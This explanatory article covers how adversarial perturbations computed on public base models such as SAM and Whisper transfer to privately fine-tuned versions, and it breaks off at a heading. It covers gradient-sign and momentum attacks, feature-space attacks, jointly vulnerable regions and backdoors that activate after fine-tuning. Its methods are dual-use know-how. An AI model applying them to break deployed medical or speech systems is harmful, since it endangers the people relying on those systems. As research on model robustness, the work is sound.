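# How fine-tuned models inherit adversarial weaknesses from the foundation models they are built on

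## Base models, fine-tuning and adversarial examples

A foundation model is a large neural network that a developer trains once on a broad body of data so that other people can adapt it to their own tasks. The initial training is called pretraining, and the adaptation is called fine-tuning. This approach became familiar with language models and is now also used for images and speech. Many developers publish the weights, the millions or billions of numbers learned in training, so anyone can download the network and build on it. The public pretrained network is the base model, and a network that starts from its weights and trains further for a particular task is a fine-tuned model.

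A hospital or company that fine-tunes a public model usually keeps the new weights private, so users see only the model's answers. But a large share of those weights may be identical or close to the public ones. An attacker can therefore use the public model to find small input changes that make it fail, then try the same changes on the private model.

Many systems can be built on one public model, so an attacker who finds a weakness in it may be able to use that weakness against many of them. Meta AI's *How Alta Daily Uses Meta’s Segment Anything to Reimagine the Digital Closet*, a post from April 2026, is about a fashion app, and its *Reimagining Independence*, from July, is about assistive robotics at the University of Pittsburgh. Such uses need not involve fine-tuning, but fine-tuning is common in speech recognition. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) note in *TransferBreaker* that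 organisations adapt public recognisers such as Whisper, especially for languages with few resources, and assume that keeping the adapted model private protects it.

### SAM and its three parts

Segmentation means marking which pixels of an image belong to which object. *Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) presented the Segment Anything Model (SAM). The user gives SAM an image and a prompt, such as a click or a box, to indicate what to outline. Meta trained the model on 11 million images with 1.1 billion masks, each marking the pixels of one object, and released it under an open licence.

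The image encoder does most of the computation. It is a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into small patches and turns each one into a list of numbers, its features, which also depend on the rest of the image. A small prompt encoder converts the click or box into numbers of the same kind. The mask decoder combines the two and outputs masks. Once the image features are ready, the prompt encoder and decoder together take about 50 milliseconds in a web browser. This design suits reuse because somebody with a special task can keep the general-purpose image encoder and retrain the parts that need less compute.

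*Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents attacks on systems built on the original SAM. *SAM 3* (2025) describes a successor with a 450-million-parameter vision encoder, and Meta AI offers that model on its *facebook/sam3* page to users who share their contact details.

### Ways of building on a base model

The lightest method freezes the encoder's weights and trains only a new decoder on its features. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Parameter-efficient tuning lies between the two, freezing the base weights and training small added parts.

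Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds a correction to chosen weight matrices. Where the base model multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$, the fine-tuned model computes

$$Wx + BAx$$

and training changes only $A$ and $B$. If $W$ has $k$ rows and $d$ columns, then $A$ is $r \times d$ and $B$ is $k \times r$, with the rank $r$ much smaller than either $k$ or $d$. For a 768-by-768 matrix and $r = 4$, $W$ holds 589,824 numbers while $A$ and $B$ together hold 6,144, about one percent. For the language model GPT-3, *LoRA* (2021) reports a 10,000-fold cut in trainable parameters. As *BaLoRA* (2026) explains, $B$ usually starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the base model. Afterwards the owner can add $BA$ into $W$ and run the result at no extra cost.

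Zhang and Liu (2023), in *Customized Segment Anything Model for Medical Image Segmentation*, used LoRA to adapt SAM to abdominal CT scans. They froze the image encoder and added rank-4 corrections to two of the matrices in each transformer block. They also trained the mask decoder, modifying it to work without a prompt and output one mask for each of eight organs plus one for the background. The updated weights came to 5.25% of the original model's size. The average Dice score, which measures overlap with the true organ outlines (100 is a perfect match), was 81.88, compared with 67.95 when they trained the decoder but left the encoder unchanged. The encoder therefore needed some adaptation for images so unlike ordinary photographs.

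Adapters are the other common addition. In *SAM Fails to Segment Anything?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2023) froze SAM's encoder and attached a small network to each layer to feed in task-specific information, such as the fine detail of the image. With the adapters and a tuned decoder, SAM's balanced error rate in finding shadows fell from 40.51% to 1.43%.

Both designs leave the encoder's original weights unchanged, but the added parts alter what each layer passes to the next, so the public encoder's features are similar to the private one's but not identical. The decoders have less in common. Xia and colleagues say that training the prompt encoder and decoder from scratch is standard practice. This slightly overstates the case for one of the models they attack, whose decoder Chen and colleagues initialized with SAM's weights and then tuned. An attacker who cannot see the fine-tuned model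 cannot tell how much of the original decoder remains.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly, and on purpose, so that a model fails on it. "Slightly" needs a number. A digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the usual rule for image attacks is that no value may change by more than a fixed amount $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. If $\delta$ is the list of all the changes, the rule reads

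$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon.$$

This is the ℓ∞ ("ell-infinity") budget, which limits how much any single value can change but lets the attacker change every value at once. Xia and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 10$, so a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 110 to 130. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) kept most of their experiments to $\varepsilon \le 16$, because people see changes of that size as slight noise, if they notice them at all.

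Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why such small changes matter, using the simplest model, a weighted sum of its inputs. If each of $n$ inputs changes by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the sum, the total rises by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every weight has size 0.01 and every value moves by one unit in this way, the sum rises by about 1,505. If the same one-unit changes had random signs, they would mostly cancel, and the typical shift would be around 4. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but the paper argues that they behave linearly enough for the same effect to appear. The attack derived from this idea worked on a wide range of models.

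### Gradient-sign attacks

The attack needs a loss $J(x, y)$, a number that measures how badly the model's output on input $x$ fits the correct answer $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives, for each colour value, how fast the loss rises as that value rises. Anyone who holds the weights can compute it in one backward pass through the network. The fast gradient sign method keeps only the signs and spends the whole budget in one step:

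$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y)).$$

One large step assumes that the gradient stays the same all the way, which it rarely does. The iterated form takes several steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\big).$$

The symbol $\Pi$ stands for projection, which moves any value outside the budget back to the nearest allowed one. For the ℓ∞ budget, this means clipping each value separately. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied this procedure, called projected gradient descent, starting from random points inside the budget. They found that different starting points led to distinct perturbations with very similar losses.

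Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added a memory of earlier gradients. Their method, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total $g$:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}).$$

The division by $\|\cdot\|_1$, the sum of the gradient's absolute values, gives each step equal weight in the total, and $\mu$ sets how much of the past to keep. Here are two steps on a made-up grey image of three pixels, with $\alpha = 2$, $\varepsilon = 10$ and $\mu = 1$:

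| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean value | 120 | 64 | 251 |
| First gradient (absolute values sum to 1) | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| Value after step 1 | 122 | 62 | 253 |
| Second gradient | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Second gradient divided by 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Running total $g$ | 0.1 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Value after step 2, without momentum | 120 | 60 | 255 |
| Value after step 2, with momentum | 124 | 60 | 255 |

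The two methods differ at pixel 1. The second gradient points down there, so the plain method undoes its first step. With momentum, the pixel keeps rising because the earlier, stronger upward gradient still outweighs the second. If pixel 1 kept rising, it would reach 130 after five steps, and projection would keep it from going higher. Dong and colleagues avoided the need for projection by setting $\alpha = \varepsilon / T$ for $T$ steps. Xia and colleagues needed it because they took ten steps of size 2 under a budget of 10.

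Momentum matters most when the attacker computes the perturbation on one model and uses it on another. Dong and colleagues built adversarial images on the classifier Inception v3 and then tested them on Inception v4. The one-step method fooled Inception v3 on 72.3% of images and Inception v4 on 28.2%. The plain iterated method fooled v3 on 100% but v4 on only 22.8%, because its perturbations were overfitted to v3. MI-FGSM, which adds momentum to the iterated method, also fooled v3 on 100% of images, and it fooled v4 on 48.8%.

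### What the attacker has and lacks

An attack that carries over in this way is a transfer attack. The model on which the attacker computes the perturbation is the surrogate, and the model that the attacker wants to break is the target. When the surrogate is a public base model and the target is a private fine-tuned version of it, the attacker holds the base model's weights and the input to be perturbed. The attacker does not have the fine-tuned weights, the data from the fine-tuning, or the correct answer for the input. Xia and colleagues put this as a constraint on the perturbation. It must have the form

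$$\delta = \mathcal{A}(f_{\text{base}}, x), \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is any attack procedure. Nothing about the fine-tuned model enters the formula, and that model appears only afterwards, when the attacker submits $x + \delta$ and its output does or does not go wrong. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream Transfer Attack*, adopted much the same setting for fine-tuned vision transformers, mainly image classifiers.

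A white-box attacker, by contrast, has the target's weights and can follow its true gradient. A query-based attacker has no weights and works out a direction from the target's answers to trial inputs, which according to Xia and colleagues takes thousands of interactions and is slow and conspicuous. Ordinary cross-model transfer, the main subject of Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, needs no queries, but the surrogate normally performs the same task as the target and was often trained on the same data. The two Inception models are a typical pair because they perform the same task with separately trained weights, whereas a base model and its fine-tuned version share weights and often perform different tasks.

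The setting still gives the attacker a lot of information, since the attacker knows which public model the target came from and holds the input. The input can reveal more than the formal definition specifies, since anyone with a CT slice can guess that the task is medical. An attacker without the input can use a universal perturbation, a single $\delta$ that makes a model fail on most inputs. The attacker can prepare it in advance from other images and add it to any new input. Zheng and colleagues regard perturbations computed for each input as the stronger threat.

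### Why the attack works on features

The gradient-sign formulas above use the loss $J(x, y)$, but in this setting the attacker usually cannot compute a useful one because they don't have the correct answer $y$. The base model may also produce the wrong kind of output. For example, SAM outlines whatever the user clicks on, while Zhang and Liu's version labels organs. Some pretrained encoders have no output layer for any task, as Zheng and colleagues point out. An attack through SAM's own mask decoder would also rely on weaknesses in the part of the model that fine-tuning changes most freely.

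What remains is the encoder. A feature-space attack pushes the encoder's features for the perturbed input as far as possible from those for the clean input:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; D\big(f_{\text{enc}}(x + \delta),\, f_{\text{enc}}(x)\big).$$

The distance $D$ can be the ordinary distance between the two sets of features, or a measure of the angle between them. The attacker uses the clean features in place of the label, so needs no knowledge of the task. The same sign steps, projection and momentum apply, with $D$ in place of $J$, but the starting point differs. At $\delta = 0$ the distance is at its minimum, zero, and the gradient of the squared distance is also zero, so the search has no direction to follow. Zheng and colleagues start from random noise within the budget.

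Speech recognition can be an exception. The base model and the fine-tuned model both transcribe speech, so an attacker who has the correct transcript, as Nafez and colleagues assume, can increase the base model's own transcription loss. Across the languages and models they tested, this attack raised the fine-tuned models' average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%.

For images, feature distance is a proxy for the attacker's goal of a wrong final output. A decoder may ignore some large feature changes and produce a wrong output after some small ones, and the fine-tuned encoder's features may not change as the public encoder's did. With MI-FGSM on SAM's features, Xia and colleagues cut the Dice score of Zhang and Liu's medical model from 81.88 to 40.83. The same attack raised the shadow model's error only from 1.43% to 4.31%, far below the 40.51% error of SAM without adaptation. Xia and colleagues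 designed a stronger attack, UMI-GRAT, to narrow the gap between the effects on the public and private encoders.

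## What a jointly vulnerable region is

The jointly vulnerable region of an input is the set of allowed perturbations that make both a public base model and its private fine-tuned version fail. An attack computed on the base model works against the fine-tuned version only if this region contains at least one perturbation. The region's size limits what an attacker can gain from the public weights alone.

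### The two sets and their overlap

In an appendix to their work on speech recognition, Nafez and colleagues write $V_b(x)$ for the set of perturbations of an input $x$ that make the base model fail, and $V_t(x)$ for the set that make the fine-tuned target fail. The jointly vulnerable region is the overlap, $V_b(x) \cap V_t(x)$. Inside it they place a third set, $V_F(x)$, which holds the "fundamental" perturbations, those whose effect on the base model survives fine-tuning:

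$$V_F(x) \subseteq V_b(x) \cap V_t(x).$$

Nafez and colleagues keep $V_F$ separate from the overlap because the overlap may also contain weaknesses specific to one pair of models. A single fine-tuned model isn't enough to tell the two kinds of weakness apart, since either kind fools both the base model and the fine-tuned one. One way to separate them would be to fine-tune several models from the same base on different data and see which perturbations fool them all. Nafez and colleagues use $V_F$ to motivate their defence and do not claim that the defence recovers the whole set.

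None of these sets is definite until somebody fixes what changes are allowed and what counts as failure. For a classifier, failure can simply mean a wrong label. A transcript, on the other hand, can be slightly wrong or useless, and Nafez and colleagues require only that the word error rate become much higher, without naming a cut-off. A general solution is to set a threshold $\tau$ on the rise in a model's loss $L$:

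$$V(x) = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,\; L(x+\delta) - L(x) \ge \tau\}.$$

A larger budget $\varepsilon$ or a lower $\tau$ can add perturbations to the set but never remove any. The budget may vary from input to input. For example, Nafez and colleagues keep the noise at least 27 decibels below the speech, so each audio sample may change by up to about 4.5% of the recording's average (root-mean-square) level. A loud recording therefore gets a larger budget than a quiet one.

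### A linear example

For a small enough perturbation, the loss rises by roughly the gradient times the change, $\nabla_x L \cdot \delta$. Suppose an input has three values, each of which may change by at most 0.1, and the gradients of the two losses are

$$g_b = (3, 1, -2), \qquad g_t = (2, -1, -2).$$

The table shows the effect of five perturbations, with a threshold of 0.25 for both models. The models give the same result for the first and third values but different results for the second.

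| Perturbation | Rise in base loss | Rise in target loss | Which model fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.1, 0.1, −0.1), the base model's sign step | 0.6 | 0.3 | both |
| (0.1, −0.1, −0.1), the target's own sign step | 0.4 | 0.5 | both |
| (0.1, −0.05, −0.1) | 0.45 | 0.45 | both |
| (0, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.3 | 0.1 | base only |
| (0, −0.1, −0.1) | 0.1 | 0.3 | target only |

An attacker with only the base model would choose the first row. That row uses part of the budget to move the second value in the wrong direction for the target, so it achieves 0.3 of a possible 0.5. The survey by Gu and colleagues describes a measure of transfer, which is the ratio of the loss the transferred attack causes to the loss an attack computed on the target itself would cause. Here the ratio is 0.6.

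At a threshold of 0.35, the base model's step no longer counts as joint, but the target's step still does. No allowed perturbation raises both losses by more than 0.45, so at a threshold of 0.48 each model still has perturbations that make it fail, but none makes both fail. Halving the budget to 0.05 halves every number in the table. The best joint rise becomes 0.225, so the region is empty at the original threshold of 0.25. A claim that two models share a weakness therefore means little unless it states the threshold and the budget.

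In this linear case, the average of two joint perturbations is always joint. Halfway between the first two rows lies (0.1, 0, −0.1), which raises the losses by 0.5 and 0.4, the averages of the rises in those rows. More generally, for any weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

$$g \cdot \big(\lambda\delta_1 + (1-\lambda)\delta_2\big) = \lambda\, g\cdot\delta_1 + (1-\lambda)\, g\cdot\delta_2 \ge \tau$$

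whenever both terms on the right reach $\tau$ on their own. The average also stays within the budget.

Real losses are curved, so the average of two adversarial changes may not be adversarial. Suppose the loss rises by $30d^2$ when one value changes by $d$. Changes of +0.1 and −0.1 each raise it by 0.3, but they average to no change, which gives the clean input, and the model handles that correctly. The region here consists of two separate pieces with the clean input between them. This problem doesn't arise when the loss curves the other way, like a hill. Any method that describes a region by weighted averages of a few points, such as one that uses simplices, has to check that the points in between are also adversarial.

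### Points, directions, subspaces and regions

Papers on this subject use several geometric terms that are easy to confuse. A single perturbation is a point. A direction has no fixed length, so it can contain both joint and harmless points. For example, half of the base model's sign step raises the target's loss by only 0.15.

A subspace contains every combination of a few chosen directions, including their reversals, so it cannot consist entirely of points that raise a linear loss. In the linear example, reversing the base model's sign step lowers both losses. In papers, the term "adversarial subspace" usually refers to a set of harmful points inside a subspace. A region is the set of harmful points itself. In the example, it is a solid block, the part of the cube of allowed changes that lies on the harmful side of two planes.

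The distinction matters for attacks restricted to a few directions. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) study perturbations confined to a subspace of $k$ dimensions and treat universal perturbations as the case $k = 1$. *How Many Dimensions Are Required To Find an Adversarial Example* (Godfrey, 2023) restricts attacks on an image classifier to a random selection of the colour values. When the selection is small, adversarial examples are hard to find even with a large budget. A region that is easy to reach when every direction is allowed can therefore be almost unreachable along a few arbitrary axes.

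### Counting the directions that two models share

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, estimated how many dimensions such regions have. They looked for perturbations at right angles to one another, so that none is a mixture of the others, and limited each to an ordinary (Euclidean) length $\varepsilon$. The steepest possible step raises the loss by about $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$, where $g$ is the gradient. Suppose that a rise of $\gamma$ is enough to cause an error, and let $\alpha = \gamma / (\varepsilon \|g\|_2)$ be the share of the steepest rise that each perturbation must achieve. (The paper prints this ratio upside down.) The largest possible number of such perturbations, for an input of $d$ values, is

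$$k = \min\big(\lfloor 1/\alpha^2 \rfloor,\; d\big).$$

The limit comes from Pythagoras' theorem. The gradient's squared components along perpendicular directions add up to at most its squared length, and each direction accounts for at least a share $\alpha^2$ of that total. Directions spaced evenly around the gradient, like the three edges at a cube's corner around its diagonal, reach the limit. If a tenth of the steepest rise is enough, up to 100 directions are possible.

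Because the formula rests on a linear approximation, Tramèr and colleagues tested the resulting perturbations on real networks. They trained pairs of networks to recognise the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, computed the perturbations on one network, the source, and tried them on the other. They counted only images that both networks had classified correctly before the perturbation.

| Average per image | Fully connected networks | Convolutional networks |
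| --- | --- | --- |
| Perpendicular directions that fooled the source | 44.28 | 15.18 |
| Directions that also fooled the target | 24.87 | 2.24 |
| Random points in the spanned space that fooled the source | 99% | 80% |
| Random points in the spanned space that fooled the target | 89% | 63% |

The last two rows are better evidence for a region because they cover points between the directions. The figures are so high that the samples presumably mixed the directions with positive weights, since reversing a direction would normally lower the loss. Such mixtures also lie closer to the gradient than any single direction does, which would explain why so many sampled points fooled the second convolutional network when so few of the separate directions did.

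The counts depend on the search method. Another method, based on convex optimisation, found only 2.58 directions on the same fully connected source, of which 0.45 transferred. A later survey, *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), notes that the directions are a good indicator of the size of the adversarial space, though they do not form a basis for it. The search also allowed large perturbations. A perturbation of length 5 spread evenly over an MNIST image changes each pixel by about 46 levels out of 255, compared with the 10 that Xia and colleagues allowed in their attacks on SAM.

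Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between the models' decision boundaries, the surfaces where the predicted label changes. Moving from an image in an adversarial direction, they reached the source network's boundary after 1.64 units on average. An undefended target's boundary was 0.32 units from the source's, and the distance grew to 0.63 for a target trained to resist adversarial examples. Even then, crossing both boundaries took about 2.3 units, and the maximum perturbation allowed was 5, so a perturbation that overshot the first boundary usually crossed the second.

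Two vulnerable models may not share their easiest attacks. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and over 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. They then altered two central pixels in every image so that the two had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. A quadratic model can rely completely on this pattern, but a linear model cannot use it. Both models were still easy to fool, but perturbations made for one no longer worked on the other. Adding the two perturbations together fooled both models, so a jointly vulnerable region still existed, but an attacker working from only one model would have missed it.

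### Directions that provably transfer

Simple models can be proved to share an adversarial direction. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos, 2018) defines an adversarial direction for a classifier at a correctly classified point $x$ as a vector $v$ such that adding some positive multiple of $v$ to $x$ changes the label.

They begin with linear classifiers, which compute $w \cdot x + b$ and answer +1 or −1 according to its sign. Among all the linear classifiers that separate a training set perfectly, one leaves the widest margin between the classes. Its weight vector $w^*$ is a weighted sum of training points, $w^* = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i$, where $y_i$ is the label of $x_i$, no $\alpha_i$ is negative and $\sum_i \alpha_i y_i = 0$. For any other classifier $(w, b)$ that separates the same data,

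$$w \cdot w^* = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i (w \cdot x_i + b) > 0,$$

because $(w, b)$ gets every training point right, which makes $y_i(w \cdot x_i + b)$ positive. Moving a point with label $y$ along $-y w^*$ thus steadily reduces the support for its correct label, whichever of these classifiers is in use, until the label flips. Charles and colleagues extend the result to two linear classifiers trained on independent samples from one distribution. With high probability, a single direction works for both classifiers on a large part of both training sets, provided that each is confidently right on most of its own data.

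They then turn to two-layer networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, and require that the output layer's weights not be negative. This makes the set of inputs labeled −1 convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. Let $v$ be the direction from a training example labeled −1 to one labeled +1. If some other −1 input could be moved along $v$ forever without changing label, convexity would imply the same for the −1 training example, but moving that example along $v$ reaches the +1 example. Therefore, on every such network that fits the data, moving any input labeled −1 far enough along $v$ changes its label.

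The theorem does not limit the size of the perturbation. In the construction just described, a full step along $v$ turns one real example into another of the opposite class, which would not count as a weakness. Charles and colleagues suggest limiting this size as a natural extension, and their experiments do limit it. They trained 50 networks and 50 linear classifiers, each on 10,000 random MNIST images. Perturbations computed on one network often fooled the others, but perturbations computed on the linear classifiers fooled the networks only slightly more often than random noise did. A common direction guaranteed for one family of models may not exist for a more flexible family.

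### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, define an adversarial region as a connected set of points around an adversarial example that all mislead the classifier in a similar way. To describe it they use local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which depends on how fast a point's neighbours accumulate with distance. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle takes in four times as many evenly spread points, or $2^2$, and the dimension is 2. In a solid, doubling the radius takes in eight times as many, or $2^3$. If $r_1, \dots, r_k$ are the distances to the $k$ nearest neighbours in increasing order, the estimate is

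$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

Neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 give an estimated dimension of about 1.4. Neighbours at 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give about 19, because the nearest points in a high-dimensional space tend to be almost equally far away.

Ma and colleagues assume that normal images lie near low-dimensional surfaces in the space of all possible images. An attack can change every pixel, so it pushes an image off its surface into a space with many more dimensions, and the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) should rise. They computed LID at every layer of a network and trained a detector on those values. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the detector ranked an adversarial image above a harmless one 98.94% of the time for the strongest attack they tried, compared with 93.77% for the best combination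 of earlier measures. A detector trained only on the simplest attack still scored 93.32% against the strongest, which led Ma and colleagues to infer that different attacks lead to regions of similar dimension.

That inference goes beyond what was measured, because the neighbours in the estimate are all normal images. The estimate describes where an adversarial example lies relative to normal data and includes no other point from the adversarial region. In *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations*, Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2021) derived upper and lower bounds on the LID of a perturbed point and found that the lower bound in particular rises with the size of the perturbation. A high LID may therefore reflect how far an attack moved the image as much as the region it reached.

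The measure also varies within a region. Some attacks have a confidence setting that makes the wrong answer win by a wider margin, which pushes the example further past the boundary. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, found that raising this setting cut the detection rate for one attack on CIFAR-10 from 89% to 40%, even when the detector was trained on the same attack at the same setting. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports that high-confidence examples, made without taking the detector into account, cut accuracy to 2% with changes of at most 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1.

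LID poorly describes the adversarial examples that two models share. In the test most relevant to shared regions, Lu and colleagues attacked a target network with examples computed on a different network. On MNIST, one high-confidence attack left the target with under 2% accuracy, and the LID detector caught only 31% of the examples. Detection rates were even lower on CIFAR-10, but many of those misses were harmless because the target classified most of the transferred examples correctly.

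### Shared data and inherited weights

Tramèr et al. and Charles et al. trained their models separately, and Ma et al. examined one network at a time. None of them studied models fine-tuned from a common base, so the overlap they found must come from something other than inherited weights. Similar training data is the obvious candidate.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give the best-known account of how data could cause it. By a feature they mean any number computed from an input, rather than specifically the output of an encoder. A feature $f$ is useful if it correlates with the label $y$, which they code as +1 or −1. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation of each input:

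$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta} \; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

A non-robust feature helps a model predict the correct label on ordinary inputs, but a small adversarial perturbation can make it misleading. Ordinary training optimizes for accuracy, so a model learns both robust and non-robust features, including faint patterns that people do not notice. Two models trained on similar data are likely to learn similar non-robust features, and a perturbation that reverses those features fools both models.

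To test whether such features help with classification, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed training images until a standard classifier assigned each to a chosen wrong class, and then relabelled the images with that class. The new labels looked wrong to a person. When the wrong classes were chosen at random, a new classifier trained only on these images still got 63.3% of the original CIFAR-10 test images right, compared with 10% for guessing. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help to identify the classes in ordinary images.

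They linked this to transfer by training five network designs on images perturbed in the same way with a ResNet-50 classifier. The designs that learned more from these images were, after ordinary training, also fooled more often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples. We would expect this pattern if the networks share features, although five designs is a small sample. Tramèr and colleagues provide further support with a perturbation that needs no model. They shifted images of 3s and 7s along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, which reduced a fully connected network's accuracy from 99.3% to 43% and a convolutional network's from 99.9% to 76%.

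Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial examples work differently. They cite Preetum Nakkiran's construction of examples that do not exploit non-robust features, do not transfer, and are not useful for training a new model. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) questions how separate robust and non-robust features are, arguing that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns that more robust ones capture.

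Fine-tuning adds a second source of overlap because it starts from the base model's weights. If the two models have the same output layer and the same test of failure, $V_t(x)$ and $V_b(x)$ start out identical and training moves them apart. The two sources are connected, because the inherited weights hold whatever non-robust features the base model learned in pretraining. Even so, if the weights matter, a version of SAM fine-tuned on CT scans should share more vulnerabilities with SAM than other models trained on CT scans do, whereas there should be little difference if shared data were the whole explanation.

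Work on detecting stolen models suggests how to check whether a fine-tuned model inherited a vulnerable region from its base model. *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes a search for "conferrable" examples, which fool a source model and models derived from it but not independently trained models. According to *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023), the derived models learn from labels that the source model assigns, whereas the independent ones learn from the true labels. The derived models need not share the source's weights, so the method tests descent in a broader sense than fine-tuning. To apply the same control to fine-tuning, a researcher could compute perturbations on the base model, apply them to its fine-tuned version and to an unrelated model trained for the same task on the same data, and compare the failure rates.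 Without the unrelated model, a high rate of transfer shows that a joint region exists, but not that the fine-tuned model inherited it.

### Natural weaknesses and planted backdoors

The weaknesses discussed so far arise in ordinary training, and an attacker only needs to download the base model and look for them. A backdoor is a weakness that an attacker plants by tampering with a model before other people adopt it, so that a chosen pattern, the trigger, later produces a chosen wrong output.

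Some backdoors stay dormant until fine-tuning. In the image-encoder backdoor that *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina et al., 2026) demonstrates, the trigger has little effect on the released encoder but becomes active after the victim fine-tunes the whole model on clean data. Such a trigger belongs to $V_t(x)$ but not to $V_b(x)$, so it lies outside the jointly vulnerable region, and searching the public model for inputs that make it fail would not reveal it.

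A backdoor that is active both before and after fine-tuning is harder to classify. If its trigger fits within the budget, it belongs to both sets and meets the formal definition of a joint weakness. It differs from a natural weakness in its origin, so it needs a different remedy. Using a trustworthy supplier protects users against planted triggers, but even an honestly trained base model has natural weaknesses that fine-tuned models can inherit.

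## Finding weak layers, patches and universal perturbations

An attacker who has only the base model can find perturbations in $V_b(x)$ by following that model's gradient, but has to guess which of them also lie in $V_t(x)$. One way to guess is to choose which part of the network to disrupt. If fine-tuning leaves a part almost unchanged, a perturbation that disrupts it in the base model should also disrupt it in the fine-tuned model. The first attacks of this kind targeted the earliest layer. Later ones targeted the layers that tests showed to be most vulnerable, or all layers at once.

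### Universal perturbations and the first layer

The idea came from work on universal perturbations. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) reports that a single perturbation with a maximum size of 10 fooled VGG-F, an image classifier, on 93.7% of validation images. After the network was trained for five more passes through a mixture of clean and perturbed training images, a new universal perturbation still fooled it on 76.2% of images. After a second round of this training, the figure was 80.0%. Each new perturbation was computed on the updated weights, so the experiment does not show whether the old ones still work after fine-tuning.

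*Data-Free Adversarial Perturbations for Practical Black-Box Attack* (2020) argues that perturbations that fool a pretrained classifier should also fool classifiers fine-tuned from it, because each output of a fine-tuned classifier may be roughly a weighted sum of the pretrained classifier's outputs. *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models* (2020) trains a network to generate a perturbation. One of the training losses acts only on the surrogate model's first layer, which is meant to help the perturbation transfer between different pretrained networks.

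Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, applied the same idea to fine-tuning and gave a reason for it. They measured how far the weights of each layer moved when they fine-tuned two convolutional networks and a vision transformer, and found that later layers moved more. Early layers respond to edges and textures, which most image collections share, so a new task gives little cause to change them. Their pre-trained adversarial perturbation (PAP) is one universal $\delta$ that makes the first layer's output $f^1$ as large as possible, on average, over the images used in pretraining:

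$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_x \, \big\|f^{1}(x+\delta)\big\|^2.$$

The formula contains no clean features or label, and the resulting $\delta$ simply causes very high activity in the first layer. A stronger version adds a second term of the same form, with random noise images in place of the photographs. The mean and spread of the noise vary from draw to draw, which keeps $\delta$ from depending on the typical brightness and contrast of the pretraining images.

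Ban and Dong tested PAP on models fine-tuned for ten classification datasets, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 levels out of 255. On a vision transformer pretrained as a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns by reconstructing hidden patches of an image, the stronger version of PAP averaged an attack success rate of 95.3%, compared with 77.7% for the best earlier method. On a ResNet-101, a convolutional network, it averaged 72.2% against 59.3%, but the error rate stayed below 15% on two of the ten datasets. The figures for all the methods are slightly too high, because Ban and Dong tried each perturbation at four stages of its training and reported the best result, which an attacker without access to the target could not do.

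In the study's comparison of layers, perturbations aimed at the middle layers did the most harm to the pretrained models on ImageNet, the pretraining data. On the fine-tuned models, the lower the layer, the better the attack worked. The perturbation that hurts the base model most may therefore be a poor choice against models fine-tuned from it.

### Training a generator

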